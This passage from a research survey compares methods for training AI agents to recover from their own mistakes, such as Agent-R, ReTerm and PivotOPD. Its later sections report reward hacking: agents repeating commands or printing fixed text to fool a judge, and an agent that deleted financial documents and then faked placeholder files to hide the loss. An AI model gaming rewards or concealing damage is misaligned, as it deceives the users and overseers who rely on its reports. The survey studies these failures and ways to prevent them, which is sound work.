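Another way to protect the first answer is to reinforce neither answer. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) tell the model when it has failed, ask it to write a short explanation of what went wrong, and let it try again. If the second try succeeds, the algorithm reinforces only the explanation. The first answer gets no credit for a later success, so training does not directly encourage the model to spoil it.

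The experiments used function calling, in which the model must pick the right software tool and fill in its inputs, and Countdown, in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model retried only the problems it got wrong. The table shows the share of these it got right on the retry, calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Model and task | First try, before | Failures repaired, before | First try, after | Failures repaired, after |
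|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B, function calling | 32.6% | 3.3% | 48.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2 7B, function calling | 66.4% | 8.9% | 72.2% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, function calling | 64.9% | 17.1% | 68.7% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 6.0% | 4.5% | 34.9% | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 31.7% | 9.2% | 41.6% | 14.9% |

The repair rate rose in all ten model and task combinations that Bensal and colleagues report, even though the failures left after training were presumably harder. First tries also improved, although training didn't reward them directly. Bensal and colleagues suggest that practice at reflecting improves reasoning in general. But they don't compare reflection with a plain second try, so some of the repairs may be due to luck.

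They also don't compare their method with an ordinary reward for right answers. *ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison, with GRPO as the baseline. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, reflection-only training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 58.8% to 61.6%, while GRPO raised it to 62.5%. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 75.6% with reflection-only training and 76.4% with GRPO.

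ScRPO adds self-correction to ordinary GRPO training. It stores the model's wrong answers to problems the model solves between a third and two-thirds of the time. Every fifth round, the model sees some of these answers, analyses the error and writes a new solution. Only the analysis gets credit. This reached 64.8% and 77.8%. Crediting the new solution as well lowered the results by 1.4 and 1.7 points, which supports rewarding only the analysis when self-correction is added to ordinary training.

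These scores measure only single answers. The evidence about correction comes from training, where the larger model's success rate at fixing stored errors rose from 15.2% to a peak of 31.9%. The collection of stored errors changed as the model improved, so the two figures are for different sets of problems.

A reflection can also be rewarded for its effect on many tasks. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), one model reads a second model's attempts at a batch of tasks and rewrites the second model's instructions. The first model's reward is the second model's average score when it repeats the batch with the new instructions. Like Shi and colleagues' reflection method, this rewards the final result rather than the improvement over the earlier attempts.

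### Several attempts with feedback

A simpler approach is to tell the model that its answer is wrong and let it try again. *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Du and Fu, 2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model a random number of attempts, from one to five, at each question. A right answer earned a reward of 1 on any attempt. Repeating a failed answer earned nothing, so the collapse that was a problem for SCoRe offered no advantage.

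With a second attempt allowed, the trained model's accuracy rose from 45.6% to 52.5%, which means it corrected about 13% of its failures. A model trained on single attempts rose from 42.3% to 43.2%, correcting less than 2%. But feedback makes this task easier than the one SCoRe addresses. The exchange ends as soon as an answer is right, so the model never has to decide whether to revise and can't change a right answer to a wrong one.

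The random limit, as in BudgetMix, discourages the careless first answers that a reward with no discount for extra attempts might otherwise encourage. First answers scored slightly higher on average than the other model's (45.4% compared with 43.5%), but they were worse on two of the five benchmarks, and the gain came from the two benchmarks with the fewest problems.

How to divide the credit between attempts depends on the goal. Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Correct*, work out the answer for a model that should solve a problem within $K$ attempts. If every attempt shares in the final success, training also reinforces the wrong ones that came before it. If each attempt gets only its own result, training gives too much weight to the early ones. They therefore multiply the credit for attempt $i$ by the estimated chance that all later attempts would fail:

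$$w_i = \prod_{j=i+1}^{K} (1 - \hat\rho_j),$$

where $\hat\rho_j$ is the success rate on attempt $j$ among rollouts that get that far. If the second of two attempts succeeds 40% of the time, the first gets a weight of 0.6, because being right the first time changes the outcome only when the second attempt would have failed.

On MATH, models trained with this weighting solved the most problems within two attempts, mainly because their second attempts improved. Crediting each attempt only with its own result favoured first attempts and used the fewest attempts overall. *ReAPO* (2026) explicitly aims for fewer attempts by training the model to minimise the number of failures before its first success, so a deliberate error always counts against the model, even if it can reliably fix the error.

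### From answers to actions

In all of these experiments on answers, the second answer completely replaces the first. But an agent's mistake can stay in its environment, and the sales manager may act on the wrong totals before a correction arrives. A reward that treats wrong-then-right as a full success, or as worth 11, doesn't account for that harm. Ildiz and colleagues' weights are based on the assumption that failed attempts do no harm, so they would give too little credit for getting an irreversible action right the first time. For such actions, a penalty on each failure is closer to what the designer wants.

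Agents also have to notice that something is wrong. Reflection-only and multi-attempt training both rely on a verifier to signal failure. An agent gets such a signal when its program fails a test, but not when it opens the wrong tax return. SCoRe doesn't tell the model that its answer is wrong, but it does tell the model when to look for an error. Prompting an agent to review every step would risk introducing new errors. After SCoRe training, the maths model still changed about 2.3% of its right answers to wrong ones. At that rate, an agent that reviewed 30 correct steps once each would have only about a 50% chance of leaving them all correct.

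Reviews are safer when the agent can check its work. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five newer models to revise their answers without special training. On logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to verify, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and no model spoiled more than 2.1% of its answers. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired 12.75% and spoiled 13.25%. An agent that can rerun a query or open a file can often verify its answers easily too, provided that it thinks to do so.

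*R³L* (2026) provides some direct evidence from agents, training them to reflect on an attempt and try again in simulated environments. Over the course of training, a 7-billion-parameter model's retry scored higher than its first attempt 73.9% of the time in ALFWorld, but only 36.5% in WebShop. The method also trains the model to imitate its verified corrections, which the researchers say keeps the skill from fading. Retrying works in a simulator because the software can restore an earlier state. An agent that can't go back has to continue from the state its mistakes left behind, and none of the rewards for second answers directly trains it to do so.

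## How are agents trained to continue from their own mistakes?

The usual method is to collect failed attempts, find a successful way to continue from each one, and train the agent on the continuation. Agents trained this way recover from mistakes more often. Two studies found that training on recovery helped more than the same amount of training on successful attempts. The gains are clearest in short simulated tasks. On long computer tasks, the trained agents notice more mistakes but still rarely finish the task.

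### Joining a failed attempt to a successful one

An agent trained only on flawless demonstrations gets no examples of what to do after a mistake. To create such examples, *Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has an 8-billion-parameter model explore each task with Monte Carlo tree search. At each point in the task, the model proposes four actions, and the search plays out several attempts to estimate how promising each position is. The resulting tree contains good and bad rollouts that start with the same actions and then diverge.

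The model then reads one of its bad rollouts and marks the first action it judges wrong. The method cuts the rollout there, adds one of ten prewritten remarks admitting the error, and appends the good branch. In the sales example, the combined rollout might show the agent exporting the wrong year, remarking that it made a mistake, and exporting the right year. The model learns to imitate the remark and everything after it, but not the mistake. Yuan and colleagues ran three rounds of this, each time collecting new rollouts from the updated model.

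They also tested recovery directly by cutting the original model's failed rollouts at a random step and having each trained model continue from there. The table shows average scores out of 100 across simulated shopping, science experiments and crafting.

| Training | Clean start | Continuing a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting good and bad attempts (a method called ETO) | 65.1 | 13.1 |
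| Correction added at the end of the failed attempt | 62.4 | 35.7 |
| Correction added at the first error (Agent-R) | 70.7 | 46.8 |

ETO did fairly well from a clean start but very badly when continuing from the middle of a failed attempt, so an agent with a good completion rate can still be poor at recovery. A model trained only on its own perfect attempts scored just 10.8 when continuing failures. Including corrections at all produced most of the improvement, and moving them to the first error added another 11 points. However, Yuan and colleagues did not match the amount of training data across these comparisons. In the last round, the shopping task alone supplied 9,000 corrected rollouts and 2,000 good ones, so some of the gain over training only on perfect attempts may come from having more examples.

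Training also changed where the model placed the first error. Before training, it marked an action about 8 to 12 steps into a bad rollout, depending on the environment. After two rounds, it marked one 3 to 5 steps in. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as better error detection, but they don't report whether the marked actions were wrong, so the model could instead have become more likely to mark early steps.

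A weakness of the method is that the good branch starts where the two rollouts separated, before the error, so the joined record describes a sequence of events that never happened in one attempt. This does little harm if the wrong table was only saved in a folder. But if the bad branch had already emailed the wrong totals, the good branch would continue as though no email had been sent, and the agent would learn to resume its plan without sending a correction.

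*STeCa* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed how errors are found and repaired. After each action, the agent plays out five attempts to the end, and the method flags the action if they succeed less often than the attempts from the step before. GPT-4o then writes a reflection that leads to the correct action, and an expert demonstration supplies the remaining steps. Five attempts give only a rough estimate of the chance of success. If an action left the true chance unchanged at 50%, the method would still flag it about 38% of the time.

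STeCa raised average success in two household simulations to 70.9%, compared with 63.3% for plain imitation and 68.6% for the best rival method. Its last stage gives more weight to examples that correct larger deviations from the demonstration. Without that stage, the average was still 69.6%, so most of the gain came from the corrected examples themselves.

### Starting from the state that the failure left

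Work at a command line can leave behind half-edited files and stray programs, which a joined record would not show. ReTerm avoids this by restarting from a saved copy of the machine, which Xie and colleagues make just before the verifier runs, so the copy doesn't include any changes the verifier makes. For the imitation stage, they had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, continue from machines on which Qwen3.5-9B had failed. They told this teacher in the prompt that the attempt had failed, but not which hidden tests it had failed, so the teacher had to find the problem by inspecting the machine.

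The prompt also set out a procedure: check what the failed attempt left behind, reread the task, work out the cause, and decide what to keep, repair or discard. The researchers removed this procedure from the training examples so the student would not come to depend on it. They kept a repair only if it passed the verifier, was correctly formatted, obeyed the task's constraints and did not keep repeating a failing command. About 10,000 repairs remained. The student imitated 6,000, and the other 4,000 supplied tasks for reinforcement learning.

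In the reinforcement learning stage, each update uses eight groups of attempts that begin from a clean start and two groups that continue from a saved failure. Agents are rewarded only for completing the task, and because the algorithm scores the groups separately, an agent gains nothing by failing first.

In ReTerm, training the model to imitate the teacher's repairs raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 20.2% to 25.8%, and the full method raised it to 34.8%. A model trained with standard GRPO scored 28.0%, solving about six fewer of the benchmark's 89 tasks than the full method.

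Xie and colleagues don't specify whether the GRPO run started from the original model or the one that had imitated the teacher, so it's unclear how much of that 6.8-point lead comes from practising recovery. If the run started from the model that had imitated the teacher, standard GRPO added 2.2 points and ReTerm's version added 9.0, which would be good evidence that the forked attempts help. If it started from the original model, the lead also includes the effect of the teacher's repairs.

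ReTerm raised the model's score on the AIME 2025 maths competition, which doesn't involve a command line or a damaged machine, from 73.3% to 93.3%. Some of the gain on Terminal-Bench therefore probably comes from better general reasoning.

Xie and colleagues also measured recovery more directly, using a language model, with manual checks, to sort the errors in each agent's Terminal-Bench runs into five types: bad plans, misused commands, faulty code or files, inadequate testing, and poor management of time or running programs. The ReTerm agent recovered from every type of error more often than the original model and the GRPO agent did, but its recovery rate was at most 32% for every type except misused commands. A misused command often produces an immediate error message, while a bad plan or a missing test may not.

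One of their examples shows what better recovery can look like. Both trained agents took over a machine on which an earlier program was still using a network port that the task needed. The GRPO agent kept launching the new program with different settings and got the same error each time. The ReTerm agent looked up what was using the port, stopped it, and then launched the new program successfully. The researchers chose this example, so it doesn't show how common the difference is.

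### Teaching a repair that the agent almost never tries

Starting from a saved failure helps little if the policy almost never tries the repair, as happened after Qwen3-8B's pivotal mistakes in ALFWorld. He et al. first tried standard *on-policy distillation*, in which the student acts and a better-informed model scores every word the student writes. The student's task failure rate fell from 79% to 56%, but failures after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49%.

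The distilled student had stopped making the original mistake, whose median probability dropped below 0.00001. But it hadn't learned the correct action, which still had a probability below 1% at every pivotal turn.

PivotOPD adds separate training for avoiding mistakes and for recovering from them. A teacher model processes each finished rollout, selects a few turns where the student may have gone wrong, and generates a better action for each. It also generates a repair for the turn or two after the mistake. In failed ALFWorld rollouts, at least one of the selected turns was within a turn of the first true pivotal mistake 78% of the time on average, more than twice the rate for randomly chosen turns.

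The teacher only names actions. A frozen copy of the student receives the named action as a hint and writes the reasoning that leads to it, so the training text stays in the student's own style. The student then trains without the hint, using two losses. Let $\pi$ be the student and $\pi_h$ the copy with the hint. At the mistake, the preventive loss is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_h),$$

and at the turns after the mistake, the recovery loss is

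$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_h \parallel \pi).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $Q$ is from $P$, averaged over outputs sampled from $P$. The order of $P$ and $Q$ therefore determines which model's outputs are used in training. The preventive loss uses responses sampled from the student, so it can only make those responses more or less likely. The recovery loss uses responses sampled from the hinted copy, so it can teach a repair that the student would almost never generate on its own.

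He and colleagues calculate the difference for a single choice of action. Suppose the student gives the right repair a probability of 0.001 and the hinted copy gives it 0.9, with only one other action available. A loss of the preventive kind, applied at that turn, pushes the repair's score up by an average of about 0.009, because the student so rarely produces the repair. The recovery loss pushes it up by about 4.5, or 500 times as much. (These figures leave out the weights that the method gives each loss.)

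To test recovery, the researchers replayed the 72 pivotal mistakes from their earlier diagnosis and had each version of Qwen3-8B continue eight times from each one. The original model completed the task in 8.3% of replays, the standard distilled model in 20.3%, a version of PivotOPD without the recovery loss in 45.8%, and the full method in 72.7%. The full method did better than the original model on 60 of the mistakes and worse on none. It also exceeded the 58% success rate that the original model reached when an oracle chose its next two actions.

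These were the original model's mistakes, so the test doesn't measure how often the trained agent would recover from the mistakes it still makes. The version trained without the recovery loss also achieved more than half of the improvement. An agent that generally acts better will complete more tasks from a bad position too, even if it has never practised there.

The recovery loss had less effect on how often agents completed ordinary tasks. The table shows the success rate of a smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B, on ALFWorld tasks from a clean start.

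| Version of PivotOPD | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 73.7% |
| Preventive loss only | 72.5% |
| Hints that don't name an action | 71.9% |
| Recovery loss only | 64.7% |
| Recovery loss in the preventive direction | 64.5% |
| Hints at random turns | 62.6% |

The preventive-only version gave the preventive loss 100 times its usual weight, which makes it a demanding comparison. Adding recovery practice gained only 1.2 points over it. An agent that avoids most mistakes has fewer occasions to recover from one. The benefit was larger in the validation runs used to choose the number of recovery turns, at 5.4 points on ALFWorld and 21.5 on WebShop. Reversing the direction of the recovery loss did more harm than leaving that loss out, which fits the argument about rare repairs.

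The full method beat all 13 rival methods on average in ALFWorld, WebShop and question answering with search, for both sizes of student model. When Qwen3-8B acted as its own teacher, it still beat the rivals under the same condition, but its ALFWorld success rate was about 10 percentage points lower than with a 122-billion-parameter teacher. PivotOPD also raised the share of software repairs solved on SWE-Bench Verified by 3.2 percentage points over the model it started from. That version had no recovery turns, so the result doesn't test learning to recover.

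Practicing recovery can slow training when the environment has to return to an earlier state. In ALFWorld, one recovery turn added about 12% to the time for each training step, because the rollout had already reached the state after the mistake. Two recovery turns added 94%, because the method had to replay the rollout in a fresh copy of the environment.

### Learning to find an error without a hint

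The CUA-Recovery test measures whether agents notice hidden errors on long computer tasks. To train agents to do this, Hu and colleagues collected failed rollouts on a separate set of workflows and had Qwen3.5-35B continue from points after the first unrepaired error. They first gave the model a hint identifying the wrong step. If eight attempts failed, the next hint added the evidence that conflicted with that step, and a third identified the affected data. If the model still failed, a teacher made one attempt.

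The researchers kept the first continuation that completed the task and removed the hints from the training example, so the model had to produce the same repair from only the history containing the mistake. The training set contained 8,577 rollouts averaging 60 steps. The model learned only by imitating these rollouts, with no reward.

Hu and colleagues also trained the same model on an equal number of tokens from successful rollouts in the same workflows. The table compares the results, with recovery averaged over the six takeover points. MyPCBench and Odysseys measure completion from a clean start.

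| Measure | Original model | Successful rollouts | Recovery rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors noticed | 19.9% | 23.6% | 35.2% |
| Partial credit after takeover | 5.0% | 10.7% | 16.1% |
| Full completion after takeover (Pass@3) | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MyPCBench (Pass@3) | 9.2% | 13.8% | 24.5% |
| Odysseys (Pass@3) | 24.1% | 28.4% | 34.9% |

Successful rollouts account for about half of the gain in partial credit but only a quarter of the gain in noticing errors. Apparently, seeing tasks done correctly helps an agent make more progress from a bad position, but learning to notice errors requires examples that contain them. Full completion rates stayed very low, and neither the original nor the recovery-trained model completed any task when it took control 20 or more steps after the error.

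The clean-start gains suggest that practicing recovery also helps with ordinary tasks, perhaps because ordinary attempts contain mistakes too. The gain on Odysseys is better evidence of this, because its live websites were not part of the training. The training workflows were built from MyPCBench tasks, so some of the larger gain on MyPCBench may come from familiarity.

The skill also carried over to other agents' mistakes. When taking over right after Kimi-K3's errors, the trained model completed 16.6% of tasks, while Kimi-K3 completed 11.6%, even though Kimi-K3 is much stronger from a clean start. By 20 steps after the error, Kimi-K3 was ahead again, at 23.1% to 15.2%.

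### Recovery with a robot arm

*Replan for Error Recovery* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that directs a robot arm to sort objects into containers. The agent can have the arm pick up an object, place it, or return to its home position, and it can declare the task done. The researchers wrote errors into simulated tasks and saved the resulting states as starting points. In these states, an object was in the wrong place, the arm blocked the camera's view, or a necessary object or container was missing.

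Unlike ReTerm, this method rewards individual steps. A program scores each state as $q = \text{progress} - \text{penalty}$, where the penalty covers errors such as misplaced objects. The reward for a pick or place action is the change in $q$, so the agent loses credit for putting an object in the wrong container and regains it by taking the object out. When the agent returns the arm home, it earns a reward for each object that comes back into view. It also earns rewards for identifying objects correctly and for the outcome of the whole attempt.

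A 2-billion-parameter model first imitated demonstrations and then trained with these rewards. The second stage raised the share of planted errors it corrected from 42.5% to 65.5%. About 70% of this gain came from blocked views, which can be fixed with a single action, moving the arm home. The model also completed more tasks overall, 34.1% compared with 19.0%. But it corrected the planted error and then finished the task without further errors in only 22.2% of cases.

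When the error states were removed from reinforcement learning, overall completion still rose to 25.0%, but the correction rate ended at 39.1%, slightly below where it began. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that a completion reward mostly improved actions after errors. The results may differ because robots seldom encountered a blocked camera or a missing object in ordinary attempts, whereas agents writing programs see failed tests all the time.

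Removing the penalty from the reward left overall completion almost unchanged at 32.0%, but the share of tasks completed without errors fell from 20.9% to 2.8%. The agent had learned to make progress while misplacing objects or grabbing the wrong ones, which shows that rewarding progress alone can encourage careless work.

Wang and colleagues then tested the model on a physical robot arm with no further training, giving it ten trials on each of five tasks. The table shows the average share of each task that it completed.

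| Real-world task | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 42.5% | 70.0% |
| Three objects | 55.0% | 73.3% |
| Four objects | 21.4% | 40.0% |
| Object in the wrong place | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Missing object or container | 45.0% | 70.0% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model never moved the arm away when it blocked the camera; afterwards, it did so 78.7% of the time. This is the clearest sign that a recovery skill carried over from simulation. The evidence for correcting misplaced objects is weaker. The 10-point gain, to 55.0%, could easily be chance over ten trials, and RoboBrain2.5, an 8-billion-parameter robot model, scored the same without this training.

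### Whose mistakes, and whose repairs?

Injected errors are easy to produce and control precisely, and the robot study shows that practising on them can help outside the simulator. But its tests used the same three kinds of error as its training. Training on the agent's own failures covers the mistakes it actually makes. These change as the agent learns, so ReTerm keeps collecting new ones. SCoRe trains a model on its own wrong answers for the same reason.

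Xie and colleagues contrast ReTerm with TermiGen, which inserts handmade errors into command-line rollouts and trains by imitation. TermiGen's 32-billion-parameter model solves 19.3% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, compared with 34.8% for ReTerm's 9-billion-parameter model. The systems differ in too many other ways for these scores to show which kind of error is better for training. None of these studies trains one agent on equal amounts of each.

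An agent may not need to train on its own errors. Hu and colleagues gathered failures from several agents, and training on the mixture still helped Qwen3.5-35B with its own mistakes. This may be because natural errors from similar agents are close enough to the learner's own.

A stronger teacher can repair failures that the student can't, but it also passes on its general skill, which makes the effect of recovery practice harder to measure. Agent-R avoids this problem by using only the model's own attempts. *Reflective Recovery* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does the same for maths problems with a simpler method. It cuts a model's failed solutions in half, samples five new endings for each, and trains the model on the endings that reach the right answer. The paper compares this with training on the same number of successful solutions.

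A 7-billion-parameter model that scored 30.0% on AIME 2025 rose to 37.5% after training on 6,000 recovery examples and to 34.7% after training on 6,000 successes. The recovery-trained model was ahead on all seven benchmarks, but usually by only one or two points. Some of that lead may come from harder problems, because the recovery set includes only problems the model has failed at least once. The first half of a failed solution may also contain no error, in which case the new ending isn't a recovery.

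The next table sets out the comparison in each study that comes closest to isolating practice at recovery.

| Method | Source of mistakes | Source of repairs | Comparison | Result with and without recovery practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-R | The agent | The agent's own search | Perfect attempts only | 46.8 and 10.8 when continuing failures |
| ReTerm | The agent | A teacher, then the agent | Standard GRPO | 34.8% and 28.0% of tasks completed |
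| PivotOPD | The agent | The agent, with actions named by a teacher | Preventive loss only | 72.7% and 45.8% of mistakes recovered |
| CUA-Recovery | Several agents | The agent with hints, sometimes a teacher | Equal tokens of successful rollouts | 35.2% and 23.6% of errors noticed |
| Robot arm | Injected | Demonstrations, then the agent | No error states in reinforcement learning | 65.5% and 39.1% of errors corrected |
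| Reflective Recovery | The model | The model | Equal number of successful solutions | 37.5% and 34.7% on AIME 2025 |

PivotOPD provides the strongest evidence that the benefit doesn't come from the teacher, because both versions it compares use the same teacher, although the full method also trains on extra responses. CUA-Recovery rules out the amount of data as the explanation, but a teacher supplied some of the repairs. Reflective Recovery controls for both the teacher and the amount of data, and it finds the smallest benefit, but in mathematics, where a wrong step does no lasting damage. Agent-R uses no teacher, but the versions it compares train on unequal amounts of data. ReTerm's measured benefit may come partly from the teacher and from extra practice.

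## What can go wrong when an agent is rewarded for recovering?

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a cleaning agent scored by the amount of dirt it cleans up. A clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up to get a good score. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of a later edition, the agent dumps its dirt back on the floor and cleans it up again. The remedy is to reward a clean floor, for example with one point for each clean square at each moment. According to the 1995 edition, a floor's cleanliness is harder to measure than the weight of the dirt.

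A reward for recovery has the same flaw if it is given for the act of repairing, because the agent then has a reason to cause errors. Rewarding the repaired state, or only the finished task, removes that reason. But agents can also perform the steps of recovery without fixing anything, or hide damage they can't repair. Both are easier than breaking things on purpose, and both have happened in experiments.

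### Which recovery rewards pay for errors?

In the sales example, a bonus of ½ for every repair lets the agent earn more by breaking and restoring the same table. Paying the bonus only once per task, and only if the task succeeds, doesn't fully solve this. Suppose an agent that makes no errors is certain to finish and earn 1. If it makes an error on purpose, it repairs it with probability $q$, finishes the task and collects a bonus $b$. Otherwise the task fails. The deliberate error raises its average reward if

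$$q\,(1+b) > 1, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{1}{1+b}.$$

With a bonus of ½, an agent gains from making an error on purpose if it can repair more than two-thirds of its errors. An agent that repairs half of them would lose by doing so, but one that repairs 80% would average 1.2 instead of 1. The incentive therefore appears as training makes the agent better at recovering. A correctness gate doesn't remove it, because the agent's final result is correct.

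The designer can remove the incentive to make errors for the sake of repairing them by making the penalty for an error at least as large as the reward for its repair. Potential-based shaping does this automatically. It also works when the check misses an error, because the score doesn't fall and repairing the error therefore brings no reward.

| What earns the reward | Can a deliberate error raise it? |
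|---|---|
| Each repair | Yes, again and again |
| One repair per task, if the task succeeds | Yes, if the agent's repairs are reliable enough |
| A better state, with an equal loss for a worse one | No |
| Completing the task from a saved error state | No, if causing the error earned nothing |

A single method can combine safe and unsafe rewards. In the robot-arm study, moving objects in and out of the wrong container earns nothing, but the reward for bringing objects back into view would encourage the agent to block the camera on purpose unless the penalty for blocking it were just as large. An agent can similarly exploit a reward for correcting its answers by spoiling its first answer and then fixing it, although a spoiled answer leaves no damage behind.

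To exploit the reward, an agent also needs to be able to cause the error. The simplest cleaning agent in *Intelligent Agents* can only move, suck up dirt or do nothing, so it can't exploit the flawed measure by making a mess. An agent with a command line can usually cause any error that it can fix.

### Practising on planted tool errors

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, train a model to reflect on and correct mistakes in calling software tools. They write that the model makes these mistakes on purpose, but a script makes them, so this isn't the cleaning agent's trick. The script breaks a correct record in one of four ways: it puts a call in the wrong order, repeats one, leaves one out or corrupts the inputs. A language model then writes a matching error message and a reflection on what went wrong. Two people spent 18 days editing the reflections for about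 5,000 training examples.

During training, the failed call and the error message are already in the history. The model writes a reflection and the next call, and its reward has up to three parts:

- how closely the reflection resembles the edited one;
- whether the calls match the reference exactly, in any order;
- how closely any final message resembles the reference.

The method averages the parts that apply, then reduces the result if the model omits a part, adds one or makes the wrong number of calls. If the reference has two calls and the model makes three, the calls don't match, and the method also applies a penalty proportional to ⅓. Adding extra calls to a repair therefore lowers the reward.

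The error is part of the prompt, so the model can't increase its reward by causing one. The method's weakness is that it gives credit for wording. If the reflection and the call counted equally, a perfect diagnosis followed by a wrong call would get half the credit. When the total is close to zero, the method instead rewards the whole response for its similarity to the reference, which helps early in training but again rewards text that sounds right. The method never runs the tool to check whether the repair worked.

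The method also penalises a reflection when the reference has none. But nearly all of the training examples contain an error, so this penalty rarely applies, and the model gets little practice at leaving a correct call alone. Kumar and colleagues' model also lacked this practice when it learned only from successful corrections, and it changed many right answers to wrong ones.

Training raised the share of planted errors that Llama 3.1 8B repaired from 0.7% to 4.7% on the first try, and from 6.8% to 26.4% within five tries. Training it only to copy the example repairs, without reinforcement learning, brought the five-try rate to 16.9%. On BFCL's ordinary multi-turn tasks, three models improved by 2.0 to 4.5 percentage points, so practice with errors didn't make them worse overall. Su and colleagues say training also reduced redundant calls, but they give no count.

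### Going through the motions of recovery

An agent can also collect a recovery reward without making or fixing any error. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that repair software and work at a command line. The agent first plans the task in stages, such as reproducing a bug, fixing it and testing the fix. Another model turns the plan into conditions written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and the agent earns a reward for each stage whose conditions it met. Code can check some conditions, but a language model has to judge others.

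One such condition might require repeated attempts to fix and retest a program. The agent could mislead the judge, Wang and colleagues warn, by running the same test several times without changing anything. They therefore added six checks, which penalise a step if the agent:

- runs the same command for the third time in a row;
- reruns a command within a stage without having changed anything in between;
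- issues only commands that do nothing or wait;
- uses a command that only prints fixed text;
- runs a script that only prints fixed text;
- takes no action at all, unless it is the final step.

A step earns nothing for passing these checks, so the agent can't increase its reward by adding steps that pass. The table shows each step's reward after the method combines the three levels of reward.

| Result of the task | Stage met its conditions | Same stage, step penalised | Stage failed its conditions | Same stage, step penalised |
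|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Failed | −0.8 | −1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The penalty is large in a completed task but at most 0.2 in a failed one, though that can still be enough. When every rollout in a group fails, all the rewards lie between −1.2 and −0.8, so their standard deviation can't exceed 0.2. The algorithm divides by the standard deviation, so a penalty of 0.2 lowers a step's advantage by at least 1. The penalty makes no difference if the stage failed anyway. When some rollouts in a group succeed but fewer than 75% do, the method uses only the completion reward, so empty repetition earns nothing and the checks don't apply.

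To test the checks, Wang and colleagues removed them from a short training run on software repair. The agent soon learned to satisfy the judge by printing fixed text and repeating commands that only read files. Repeated commands rose to 66.8% above the original model's level, while the agent trained with the checks used almost none. Without the checks, the agent also made 18.7% more tool calls and solved 49.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.0% with them.

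The near absence of repeated commands is weak evidence, because the same rules counted and penalised them. An agent could probably get around the rules by making a trivial edit between two identical tests. The difference of 33 solved issues out of 500 is better evidence, because each project's own tests decide whether an issue is solved. However, that difference comes from a single comparison.

Fixed rules can also penalise sensible behaviour, such as waiting for a server to start or rerunning a test that fails at random. When Xie and colleagues screened ReTerm's example repairs for pointless repetition, they had a language model review the suspicious cases in context. The model was told to allow necessary waiting and tests rerun after a different repair. This kind of review is slower than applying a fixed rule, but it can distinguish real persistence from repetition that only looks like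 effort.

### Repair or concealment?

An agent that has caused damage may try to make it look repaired. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a test of a 9-billion-parameter agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The agent had to process a set of financial documents and extract the invoice amounts. It accidentally deleted the documents, searched for them and concluded that they were gone. It then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand, reasoning that the evaluation probably checked only the final state.

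The agent could have repaired the damage only by restoring the documents from a copy. If there was no copy, it could have told the user what had happened. Placeholder files restore only what someone is likely to check. A milestone that required files with the right names would have counted them as a recovery. Comparing them with a copy that the agent couldn't alter would have shown that the documents had not been restored.

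The attempt scored zero, so the concealment earned no reward. The case still shows that an agent can detect a serious error, recognise that it can't undo it, and choose to hide it. Better error detection wouldn't have prevented that. Ivison and colleagues had trained the agent with an outcome reward alone, so the case isn't evidence against recovery rewards. They checked only lightly for gaming and found two clear cases, which isn't enough to estimate how common such behaviour is.

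Despite the zero, verifiers may often miss this. When a language model reviewed the 14,601 training tasks that Ivison and colleagues first generated, it judged 76.4% of the verifiers too weak to ensure a correct solution. The researchers repaired most of the faulty tasks and dropped the rest. A model trained on the resulting set solved 65.6% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench Lite, compared with 59.8% for one trained on the original set.

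Xie and colleagues took ReTerm's tasks from TMax-15K, whose name and size suggest that it is the version before these repairs. If so, some of the recoveries ReTerm learned from may have satisfied a weak verifier without fully fixing the damage.

### Rewarding an honest report

An agent rewarded only for completing its task gets 0 if it admits that it deleted the documents. If it hides the loss, it gets 0 if the verifier catches it and 1 if not, so hiding the loss can raise its reward but can't lower it. A separate reward for honesty gives the agent a reason to tell the truth.

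OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes such a reward, which the company introduced in 2025. After its main answer, the model writes a second output, called a confession, which is scored only for honesty. The model earns more reward if it truthfully admits to gaming a test or breaking an instruction. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*, the confession must list the explicit and implicit objectives and constraints the answer was supposed to satisfy.

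ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* describes how OpenAI's researchers added confessions to GPT-5's ordinary reinforcement learning. In 25% of cases, the model performed a task and then reported any violations of OpenAI's safety policy, and the researchers trained it on the report instead of the task. The newsletter concludes that such training can help detect misbehaviour, which is a more modest result than preventing it.

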